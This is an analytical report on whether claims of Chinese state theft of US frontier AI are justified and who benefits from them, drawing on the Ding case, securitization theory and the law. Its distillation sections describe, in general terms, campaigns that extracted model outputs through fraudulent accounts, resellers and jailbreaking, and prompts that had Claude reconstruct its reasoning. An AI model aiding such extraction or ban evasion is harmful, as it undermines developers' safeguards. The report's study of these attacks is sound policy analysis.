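# Who Gains from Framing Frontier AI Security Around Chinese State Theft

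## What is claimed about Chinese theft of frontier AI, and what do critics say lies behind the claim?

A few US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. US officials, these companies and several Washington think tanks warn that the Chinese state, or firms acting with it, steals this technology from its developers. This report calls that warning the theft claim. People now use it to argue for chip export controls, defense spending and limits on models that anyone may download. Critics respond that those who make the claim stand to gain from it, an argument this report calls the incentive critique.

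The dispute is harder to follow than it should be, because "stealing AI" can mean the loss of very different things.

### What there is to take

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) put model weights first among the targets for theft. Weights are the numbers that hold what a model has learned in training. A leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes, which is awkward but not impossible to smuggle out. Anyone with the file can run and alter the model without the research team, the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars it took to make.

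Algorithmic secrets are the know-how behind a model, including its design, the order of the training steps, and the tricks that turned out to work. Such a secret may fit into a sentence or two and can leak from an internal chat. Researchers also often take these secrets with them, quite openly, when they change employers. Training data includes text scraped from the internet, examples that people write by hand, and ratings of a model's answers. Chip designs are valuable too, though Toner notes that a thief can do little with them without a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those.

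A model's outputs are the answers it gives to anyone with an account. A rival can collect them in bulk and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. US developers accuse several Chinese firms of doing this in breach of the developers' terms of service. Distillation speeds up a rival's work, but as Toner told the senators, it cannot deliver a copy of the model itself.

The theft claim also combines four assertions, each of which needs its own evidence: occurrence (it happened), attribution (who did it, and for whom), importance (how much it matters) and remedy (what should be done). The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026, illustrates the first three. That Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential Google files is a claim of occurrence. In the Justice Department's press release on the verdict,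 *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a senior FBI official made a claim of attribution by saying that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, made a claim of importance in the same release when he said that Ding had put US technological leadership at risk.

In October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to Ding, including a startup he had founded and the incubator that had given it seed money, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). There may be good reasons to penalize an investor, but proof that an employee copied files does not by itself show that sanctions on his backers are the right response.

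### What the Ding case established

Ding joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's summary of the trial evidence, he uploaded the files to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. In Toner's terms, this was mostly hardware. The list of stolen secrets includes no model weights.

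While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, telling investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, a program to attract skilled people to China, and wrote that he would help the country reach the international level in computing power. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* quotes his lawyer, who told the jury that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them.

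The jury found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, the charge that concerns the Chinese state, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They need not show that the government had any part in it. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria had said in an order reported by Courthouse News that the statute does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. So even in January the jury had not found that Beijing ordered the theft, paid for it or knew of it, and the FBI official who said "on behalf of" went further than the verdict. The same phrase appears in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank.

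In August Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage, finding the evidence insufficient for a rational jury to conclude that he knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The judge wrote that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

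The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction. Responding to the October sanctions, China's commerce ministry said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, ABC News reported. Both the ministry and US prosecutors clearly have an interest in the positions they take.

An acquittal of this kind shows only that prosecutors could not prove their case, and the Chinese state may still have been involved. Intelligence agencies form judgments on weaker evidence than a criminal court accepts, and on evidence they never publish. Still, people can now publicly cite the case only as an example of theft by a man with Chinese business plans.

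Accusations also differ in how much responsibility they assign to the Chinese government. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models and wrote that the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The government could have been aware of the distillation without having asked for it.

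Weights are the most valuable item on the list, but the public record contains no confirmed case of a state stealing those of a frontier model. When Toner listed for the Senate the trade secrets already stolen from leading firms, she named a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, the Ding case, and a spring 2026 breach at Mercor, a training data supplier that lost four terabytes. None of these thefts included weights, and she did not attribute the Mercor breach to China. Eight days later, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), her CSET colleague Andrew Lohn told a congressional commission about the recruitment and coercion of researchers, billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips, and the accusations of distillation, but he did not list any stolen weights either.

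Thefts could go unreported, because a company may fail to notice one or may notice and keep quiet. Toner told the same senators that Congress and the executive branch see little of what happens inside the frontier developers. Lohn thinks China's motive to steal AI is growing. He said China had limited reasons to do so until recently, but the best models had begun to give an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic was withholding one of them, Mythos, from general use, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. His argument about motive is sensible, but the claim about theft of model weights remains a forecast.

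### The incentive critique

The AI Now Institute, a research group that argues for tighter public control of large technology companies, gives the fullest general statement of the critique. Its *AI's False Gods* (2025) describes the idea of a US-China arms race in AI as "a critical asset for US AI firms". According to the institute, the idea brings these firms support from their own government and possibly from others, shields them from regulation by making calls for accountability look like attacks on the national interest, and helps make them too strategically important to fail. The institute says industry used the argument for years mainly to fend off rules, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust bills in 2022. More recently, it says, the argument has served to win investment, subsidies and export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

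*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in the AI policy outlet Transformer, reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Altman reportedly added that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Years afterwards, in its comments on the Trump administration's plans for AI, OpenAI cited China in support of every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data.

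The article's strongest criticism is about remedies, because officials have used the need to beat China to justify opposite policies. Under President Biden, they argued that the United States had to cut off China's supply of advanced chips, while under President Trump they argued that it had to spread American chips and software as widely as possible. Anthropic favored the restrictions; Nvidia, which sells the chips, called them misguided. If people can cite the same danger to support whatever policy they already preferred, the danger is probably not what determines the policy.

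Transformer also reports an innocent explanation for at least part of the reversal. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and if it isn't, the case for cutting off China's access to chips is much weaker. People who disagree about the technology can therefore sincerely disagree about how to respond to China.

Critics tend not to distinguish between three versions of their argument, which need different evidence and prove different things. One is that the speakers are insincere. An earlier AI Now Institute text suggests this when it describes industry interests as "cynically" promoting the race argument against antitrust law. To prove insincerity, a critic has to show that people said one thing in public and believed another. The remark about Altman's sales pitch doesn't show this, because it is one official's view of how Altman used the story, and people sometimes pitch things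 they believe.

Another version of the criticism accepts that the speakers are sincere, but holds that funders, employers and governments may select people who already hold the view or reward those who adopt it. The earlier AI Now Institute text describes a 2021 letter in which twelve former senior defense officials warned that antitrust bills would harm national security. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organizations linked to or funded by large technology companies. The signatories may all have been sincere, but readers will take their agreement for twelve independent judgments when the same money may have influenced them all.

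The last version holds that the framing benefits certain groups whatever anyone believes. This is the main argument of the institute's 2025 chapter. Transformer reaches the same conclusion, after granting that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". This version is the easiest to prove, since contracts, lobbying positions and sales figures are often public, but it is the least useful for judging whether the danger is real. The benefits are also uneven, so gains and losses have to be counted group by group. The AI Now Institute calls the race a "double-edged sword" because export controls have closed a huge market to Nvidia and others.

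The critics have interests of their own. The AI Now Institute wants regulation that the race argument helps to block. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to the article, the foundation also funded CSET, where Toner and Lohn work. The same foundation has therefore paid for research that warns of China acquiring AI and for journalism that attacks the story of a race with China.

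### Theft is one thing and the race another

Both of these critical works, the Transformer article and the AI Now Institute's discussion of the arms race, are about the race between the United States and China. Neither examines a case of theft or concludes that the thefts are invented. The Transformer article disputes the claim that both countries are racing to build AGI and that whichever gets there first will dominate permanently. It points out that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. This is useful evidence about Chinese policy, but it has no bearing on whether anyone copied files from Google.

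Lohn and Toner both separate the claim that China steals AI technology from the claim that it is racing the United States. Lohn told the commission that China appears to be running a different race from the American one. US companies want the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese companies want reach and offer free models that are good enough for many uses. In the same testimony he said that China is "certainly taking active steps to acquire the technology". Toner takes the competition seriously, but she also warned the senators that Chinese engineers are innovative and that policy should not assume their progress comes from theft alone.

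The race matters to the theft claim only because it affects how serious a theft is. If the first country to reach AGI will rule the rest, even a partial set of chip designs could help decide the outcome, and extraordinary measures look reasonable. If China mostly wants cheap models in wide use, stealing the same designs causes a serious commercial loss of a kind that courts already handle. Criticism of the race story can therefore weaken claims about how serious theft is and how to respond to it, but it doesn't change the evidence about whether theft occurred or who was responsible.

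## How does an issue come to be treated as a threat to national survival?

The ordinary remedy for trade secret theft is a lawsuit or a prosecution. Governments usually add emergency sanctions or new export rules only when enough people come to see the theft as a danger to the whole country. Scholars of international relations call that change securitization, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

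### The theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security* (1998). They and their colleagues are known as the Copenhagen School. In their account, a securitizing actor, usually a powerful one, declares that something valuable faces an existential threat and that someone must act at once to save it. The valuable thing, called the referent object, is most often a state but can also be an ecosystem or humanity as a whole. This declaration is a securitizing move, and it succeeds when an audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts it. The issue then passes from ordinary politics into emergency politics, where the actor can take measures that the usual rules would forbid or slow down.

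The reverse process is desecuritization, in which an issue returns to ordinary political bargaining. For AI theft, that would mean relying on trade secret law, contract claims and the companies' own security teams. The Copenhagen School generally prefers this outcome. Rita Floyd explains in *Security and the Environment* (2010) that Buzan and his colleagues expect securitization to weaken democracy, close down debate and feed the security dilemma, in which each state's defensive steps alarm the others. They accept that a state sometimes has no choice but to securitize an issue, for example when it faces an "implacable or barbarian aggressor".

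None of this depends on whether the threat is real. In a passage that Floyd quotes, the three scholars write that they do "not try to peek behind this to decide whether it is really a threat". They study how a claim about danger gains political force, which requires a speaker and an audience whether the danger is real or invented. A scholar who shows that US officials have securitized AI theft has therefore described what the officials and their audience did. The theory cannot be used to determine whether Chinese firms took anything.

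### Professionals and beneficiaries

The 1998 theory also does little to explain why actors securitize issues, which is the subject of the incentive critique. Later scholars have tried to explain this.

Didier Bigo and others in the Paris School think that a focus on speeches misses much of what happens. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and colleagues, 2010) instead examines the daily routines of people who work in security, including police, soldiers, customs officers, intelligence staff and the private companies that work for them. They form what the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called a field, a social space whose members compete for the same things. Agencies expand into one another's areas of work or defend their own, and they draw authority from their claim to know what everyone else should fear.

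The group's main example is the blurring of the line between police work and soldiering. Since the 1970s, Western police forces have increasingly worked across borders against terrorism and organized crime, while armies have taken on security tasks at home. Officials usually attribute this to threats becoming global. Balzacq and colleagues attribute it more to struggles between the professions over who does what than to any dramatic change in crime or violence.

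People can serve the interests of their field without planning to, because their training and habits already incline them to. This could explain how agencies and contractors might come to favor one view of China without anyone plotting or lying. The explanation is hard to test, since an analyst can find professional rivalry behind almost any policy, including a sound one.

Floyd asks more directly who benefits. In a "referent object benefiting" securitization, the thing in danger gets protection. In an "agent benefiting" one, the actor gains instead, perhaps by securing its funding or a reason to exist. Floyd tells them apart by checking whether officials' actions fit the danger they described. If so, Floyd infers that they meant to protect the referent object. If not, it is reasonable to suspect that they raised the alarm for their own benefit.

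Floyd's case study is the Clinton administration, which presented environmental damage as a threat to the security of the American people but did not adopt policies to match. She concludes that the administration itself was the beneficiary. She also shows that desecuritization does not always reopen debate, contrary to what the Copenhagen School expects. Under George W. Bush, these environmental issues lost their security label and then nearly disappeared from the administration's agenda.

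Floyd claims to find politicians' intentions, not their motives. In *Security and the Environment* she notes that nobody can know for sure why Al Gore became interested in the environment rather than the economy, but that an analyst can know what a politician aims to achieve by making the environment a security issue.

Her distinction works less well for stolen AI. When an AI company warns that China is taking its models, the company is both the securitizing actor and the owner of what needs protecting. It would benefit from a good security policy whether its warning was selfless or self-serving, so we can't tell from the benefit which kind of securitization took place. Comparing words with deeds still helps somewhat, because a company that warned loudly about theft but guarded its own servers badly would give us reason to doubt its motives.

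### What researchers have found in texts about AI

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) collected twenty-five texts from US government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted the codes and checked which ones tended to appear together. They distinguish threat language, which names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action, from risk language, which describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions.

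Government writers used both, and the choice seemed to depend on the institution. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, referred to China 696 times in its 2019 report. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codes in that report and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.60 percent and "regulation" 20.32 percent. Most of the scientific and technical groups wrote about a danger to humanity rather than to the United States. Two of the twenty-five texts treated AI as an ordinary political matter.

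These counts show what a text is about better than they show how alarmed its author was. The highest militarization figure that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report, 43.7 percent, comes from a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, a subject that is hard to cover without discussing the military. They suspect that threat language was more common under the first Trump administration than under Biden, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

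One argument about theft is that a policy motivated by rivalry with China can also benefit people outside that rivalry. If Washington made companies guard their model weights so that China couldn't steal them, the same precautions would help keep the weights from malicious groups everywhere.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared US, EU and Chinese official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. They used software to link words that occurred within fifteen words of each other and measure how well connected each word was. In the US texts, the best-connected term was "risk". The terms most closely tied to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability" in the US texts, "health" and "security" in the EU texts, and "stability" and "testing" in the Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words while governing different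 things. The Chinese result may partly come from the language, because *anquan* means both safety and security.

No term for a foreign rival ranks in the top five in the US texts on either of the study's two measures of importance. The leading terms include privacy, education, employment and finance. Official American writing on AI was therefore not uniformly about China, though the sample matters here too, since it includes the Biden order that scored so low on militarization in the other study.

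He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed 62 academic publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", along with documents from government bodies and think tanks, and traced the phrase to an October 2018 Wired article. Many of the publications accept the idea, pointing to AI's military uses and the money both countries are putting into them. Critics say the phrase exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms and defense contractors, and does damage by encouraging militarization and discouraging joint research. Some of those critics still think the people who use the phrase partly believe it, and a smaller group of authors accepts that the story rests in part on "genuine security concerns".

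The evidence of exaggeration in this literature mostly concerns China's progress in AI. One author, for example, counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones. Such figures do little to weaken the theft claim, because a country that is behind has more reason to steal.

### The April 2026 memorandum

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum on April 23, 2026 accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. The memorandum shows how the theory applies in practice and where it becomes hard to apply.

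Kratsios is the obvious securitizing actor. His formal audience was the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. He also told the public on X that the campaigns were meant to "steal American AI", MeriTalk reported.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill on the subject the day before, so Congress hardly needed persuading. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations in February, OpenAI in a letter to members of another House committee, according to Defense One (2026). One could equally say that the companies made the securitizing move and the White House was the audience that accepted it.

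The referent object, the thing said to be threatened, is American AI, or what Kratsios called "American expertise and innovation", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. He described distillation as a "threat" to US innovation and as "acts of malicious exploitation", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

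Kratsios used strong language about problems that may be serious, but he did not argue that they threaten the survival of the United States. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he conceded the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical analysis, notes that he also accepted legitimate distillation as an essential part of AI development. Much of the harm he described was commercial, because rivals could sell cheap products that look comparable on some tests. He added that copiers could strip out security protections and the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

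Kratsios announced that the administration would share information with US companies about foreign distillation attempts, help the companies coordinate with one another, work with them on defenses, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

Whether these measures are exceptional depends on the definition. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, proposes that measures in liberal democracies are exceptional when legislators pass new laws to deal with the threat, when the government receives emergency powers, or when it uses its existing security apparatus or emergency laws to address a new kind of problem. Floyd counts anything possible under existing, non-emergency law as ordinary.

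By that definition, the memorandum is almost entirely ordinary. It was a nonbinding policy statement with no sanctions or other enforcement, as The Next Web reported. The information sharing comes closest to being exceptional, because it is fairly new for federal security agencies to give companies intelligence about how foreign rivals use the companies' chatbots. But the Just Security article compares this to existing practice in cybersecurity, where Congress wrote rules for such sharing in 2015.

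The House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, goes much further. It would require the government to publish a list of "attackers" and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. It would also let the president freeze their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The bill easily meets Floyd's definition because it combines a new law with a new use of an existing emergency statute. Yet presidents have used that statute for so many sanctions programs that declaring an emergency is partly a legal formality.

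In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, Kratsios wrote in threat language but announced mostly measures that go with risk language. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that wants a tougher response, argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the White House should add specific ways to hold the distillers accountable and should address their access to advanced chips.

When a government acts mildly after a strong warning, the mismatch is a reason to look for an explanation, but self-interest is only one candidate. Floyd's comparison of words with deeds might suggest that the warning served some other purpose. There is a more ordinary explanation in this case. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that President Trump was about to visit Beijing, and a government may hold sanctions back because the threat of them is useful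 in negotiations.

### Objections to the theory

A theory about how people construct threats tends to make every warning sound contrived. The criminologist Ian Loader addresses this problem in a symposium that opens with Floyd's *Symposium introduction*. He compares studies of securitization with studies of moral panics, in which a society overreacts to some crime or group. He argues that scholars in both fields commonly engage in "critique by insinuation", assuming that the rhetoric is inflated and the response excessive without showing that they are.

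Parties to a dispute can use the vocabulary in the same way. The Fudan University analysis says "pan-securitization" marks the American debate over distillation, which implies that US officials are exaggerating a technical and commercial dispute. The analysis also makes specific arguments about what distillation can and cannot transfer, which deserve an answer on their merits and are not strengthened by calling the American response securitization.

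Scholars have also struggled to say what counts as exceptional. Floyd shows that the Copenhagen School defines securitization inconsistently. In one passage of their 1998 book, Buzan and his colleagues make emergency action a component of securitization. In another they require only that someone argue that an existential threat exists, and in a third they let the audience decide whether securitization has succeeded. Governments also handle migration, climate change and even terrorism largely through routine law and administration. Some scholars therefore describe a separate process, "riskification", which leads to permanent programs for reducing vulnerability rather than emergency measures.

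In Floyd's 2016 account, securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat, someone changes their behavior in response, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat. The threat need not be existential, and no audience has to approve. By this definition, the April memorandum would count as successful securitization as soon as agencies acted on it. But the definition is broad enough to also cover a manager who cites hackers as the reason for a new password rule and gets the staff to follow it.

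The theory also has no test for justified alarm, which is a serious gap if some threats are real. In an article on states and last resort, Floyd calls the Copenhagen School's general preference for desecuritization "impractical in the face of real threats". Her reply, which Floyd, in *The Morality of Security* (2019), develops at length, is a set of criteria based on just war theory, the long tradition of thought about when and how a state may fight. Five of them govern the decision to securitize:

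- There is an objective existential threat, one likely enough to endanger the survival or essential character of, for example, a political order.
- The thing under threat deserves protection, which for Floyd depends on whether it serves basic human needs.
- The actor sincerely intends to protect it.
- The expected good outweighs the expected harm.
- Securitization has a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

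Floyd thus treats the reality of the threat and the sincerity of the speaker as separate requirements. An official's honest belief does not make a danger real, and without a real danger, meeting the other criteria cannot justify anything. A real danger also does not excuse an actor who is using it for another purpose. The criteria are meant for measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, so the information sharing in Kratsios's memorandum hardly needs this kind of defense. Harsher measures might need it, and their supporters would then have to show much more than lost sales.

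Critics doubt that anyone can reliably apply the first criterion. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, objects that judging a threat requires judging another state's capabilities and intentions, both of which are highly uncertain. Andrew Lohn's forecast that China will want to steal models it can't otherwise study is such a judgment. Loader points out that officials often deny securitizing anything, so they may not accept that the criteria apply to them. Floyd deliberately makes the criteria strict, and she allows that no real-world securitization may ever have met them.

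## What counts as theft, and how did the accusations against DeepSeek widen the word?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems almost as well as OpenAI's best and that anyone could download for free. Within days, people in Washington were asking whether DeepSeek had taken R1's abilities from OpenAI. They suspected distillation, which has since become the most common form of the theft claim. How well the word "theft" fits depends first on what distillation can take from a model.

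### How distillation through a commercial service works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 to make a small model, the student, behave like a larger one, the teacher. Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google still makes its fast Gemini Flash models this way and that academics routinely distill commercial models for research. In the original method, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible answer. Commercial services mostly return only finished text, so an outsider has to train the student on that text.

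The outsider writes many prompts focused on one skill, such as writing software. A program submits them through the developer's API, which lets a customer's software query the model, and saves the answers. The outsider discards the poor answers and trains the student on the rest. For each prompt x and answer y, the training program adjusts the student's weights θ to raise the log probability that the student would give the same answer, log p_θ(y | x). With enough examples, the student begins to handle new prompts of the same kind the way the teacher does.

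The teacher's weights do not appear in this calculation. The student has its own weights, usually different in number and arrangement, and many different settings of them will produce similar text. So the distiller never gets a file that runs the teacher, and learns little about abilities that its prompts didn't touch. The distiller still needs a good model to start from, chips to train it on, and people who know how to train it.

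A teacher model can also help without supplying answers to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so something has to score the attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a rubric for this purpose. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such reasoning can be more useful than the answer because a student model can learn a method from it, so developers often hide their models' actual reasoning. Claude's reconstructions for DeepSeek may or may not have matched its actual reasoning.

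### From a broken contract to theft

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. That would break OpenAI's terms of service, which forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further on Fox News, saying there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models and that theft of intellectual property was possible. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks published the evidence.

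In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party dropped most of the caution. Its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, and called this stealing. Much of the committee's information about the distillation came from OpenAI. In the subtitle, the committee also called DeepSeek the party's latest tool for spying and stealing, although its evidence of ties to the state mostly concerned where users' data went and how the chatbot censored its answers.

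DeepSeek's researchers denied the central charge, that R1 had learned by copying reasoning written by OpenAI's models, in responses to reviewers at Nature, which published the R1 research in September 2025. They acknowledged that the model underneath R1 had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text.

In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the same committee with a more specific complaint, saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used disguised third-party routes to get around its access restrictions. It also accused the company of free-riding on American research. OpenAI was now alleging deception as well as a breach of terms, and deception matters much more in law.

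Later that month, Anthropic published the most detailed company account, which reported that three Chinese firms had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the company that had started the alarm, for about 150,000, or less than 1 percent. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the firms went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the distillation prompts with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

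Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it caught MiniMax in the middle of a campaign, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check the logs behind these claims, but the claims are specific, and Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services.

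Anthropic described the campaigns as attacks and the extraction as illicit, but it didn't use the word "theft" or say that Beijing had ordered the campaigns. It described the Chinese state as a possible beneficiary, warning that foreign labs could feed the extracted capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems.

### From companies to China

Kratsios's White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by PC Gamer, accused "foreign entities, principally based in China". He described campaigns that used proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, ASIS International reported. Axios wrote in its headline that the United States was accusing China itself. The Washington Examiner called the campaigns espionage and wrote that the entities were "cracking into" American networks. A reader of the Examiner could reasonably have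 concluded that hackers were copying model files, which is not what Kratsios had described. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

Some politicians were no more careful. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the House bill on model theft, accused China in general rather than particular companies. WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms* quotes him as saying that "China is best at going in and basically stealing it".

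By June, Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3, Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

Then, on September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account. The agencies listed which American models and skills each firm had targeted. They said the firms had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024. They described gray-market resellers,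 called "transfer stations", that sell access at a fraction of the official price, and software that strips identifying data from requests. They also classified much of the conduct using MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of methods for attacking AI systems, which suggests they wanted security teams to treat it as an attack rather than a business dispute.

The agencies said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. They did not assert that it ordered, paid for or coordinated them, and SecureWorld points out that they offered no direct evidence of state direction. They described firms querying models through accounts, not copying weights. In a passage quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies wrote that the firms had gained unauthorized access and so violated the developers' terms of use. That passage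 does not use the word "steal" or name China as the culprit, but the article's headline does both. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also goes further than the agencies' claim of likely awareness, stating that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice without directing it.

*AI Transfer Stations*, a Ministry of State Security notice of June 8, 2026, described services that sell bulk access to Chinese and foreign models and warned people about leaks of personal data. The notice is public evidence that Chinese officials knew about the resale market, but it does not establish whether they knew that six companies were using the resellers for distillation. In April, Toner had urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether the firms coordinated their efforts, with or without government help. The agencies' public answer in September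 addressed only government awareness.

The advisory is also less independent of the companies' accusations than it may look. The agencies cited industry disclosures about proxy networks and repeated Anthropic's February account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours. They may well have intelligence of their own, but the public record doesn't show how much the three agencies discovered and how much the developers told them.

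### The word in law

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) goes through the main kinds of intellectual property and concludes that distillation is not theft of any of them.

Copyright may protect a model's software, but a distiller never sees the software. The model's answers mostly have no copyright, because American law requires a human author. Patents are also hard to apply, since training on a model's answers doesn't by itself mean using a patented method, and the frontier developers have not claimed that it does.

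The trade secret question is closer. A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and answers available to anyone with an account are hard to describe that way. The developers' best argument is that mass distillers use coordinated accounts and jailbreaks to learn far more than an ordinary customer could. They have one helpful precedent, *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed over the mass scraping of life insurance quotes from a website. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling applies to distillation, because the quotes came from a proprietary database and the case also involved allegations of copied code.

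Toner was less categorical. She told the senators that distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means when it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. Sokhansanj also accepts that the answer would change if distillers got hold of nonpublic material such as a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence of that in July 2026. Anthropic had reported that Moonshot tried to "extract and reconstruct" Claude's reasoning traces, and in September the agencies accused DeepSeek of getting models to narrate their reasoning despite the developers' restrictions. Both accusations come close to what Sokhansanj described. But a model that imagines its reasoning on request is writing new text, and a developer would have a much stronger trade secret claim if it could show that a firm had obtained the hidden original.

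The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the law concerns which information a person may reach, not why they want it. By the same reasoning, a customer who is allowed to query Claude does not exceed authorized access by using the answers for a forbidden purpose.

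A firm that returns under a false name after a developer bans it is in a worse legal position. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the CFAA convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to access protected records. On this view, using false accounts may be a crime even though the training that follows is not.

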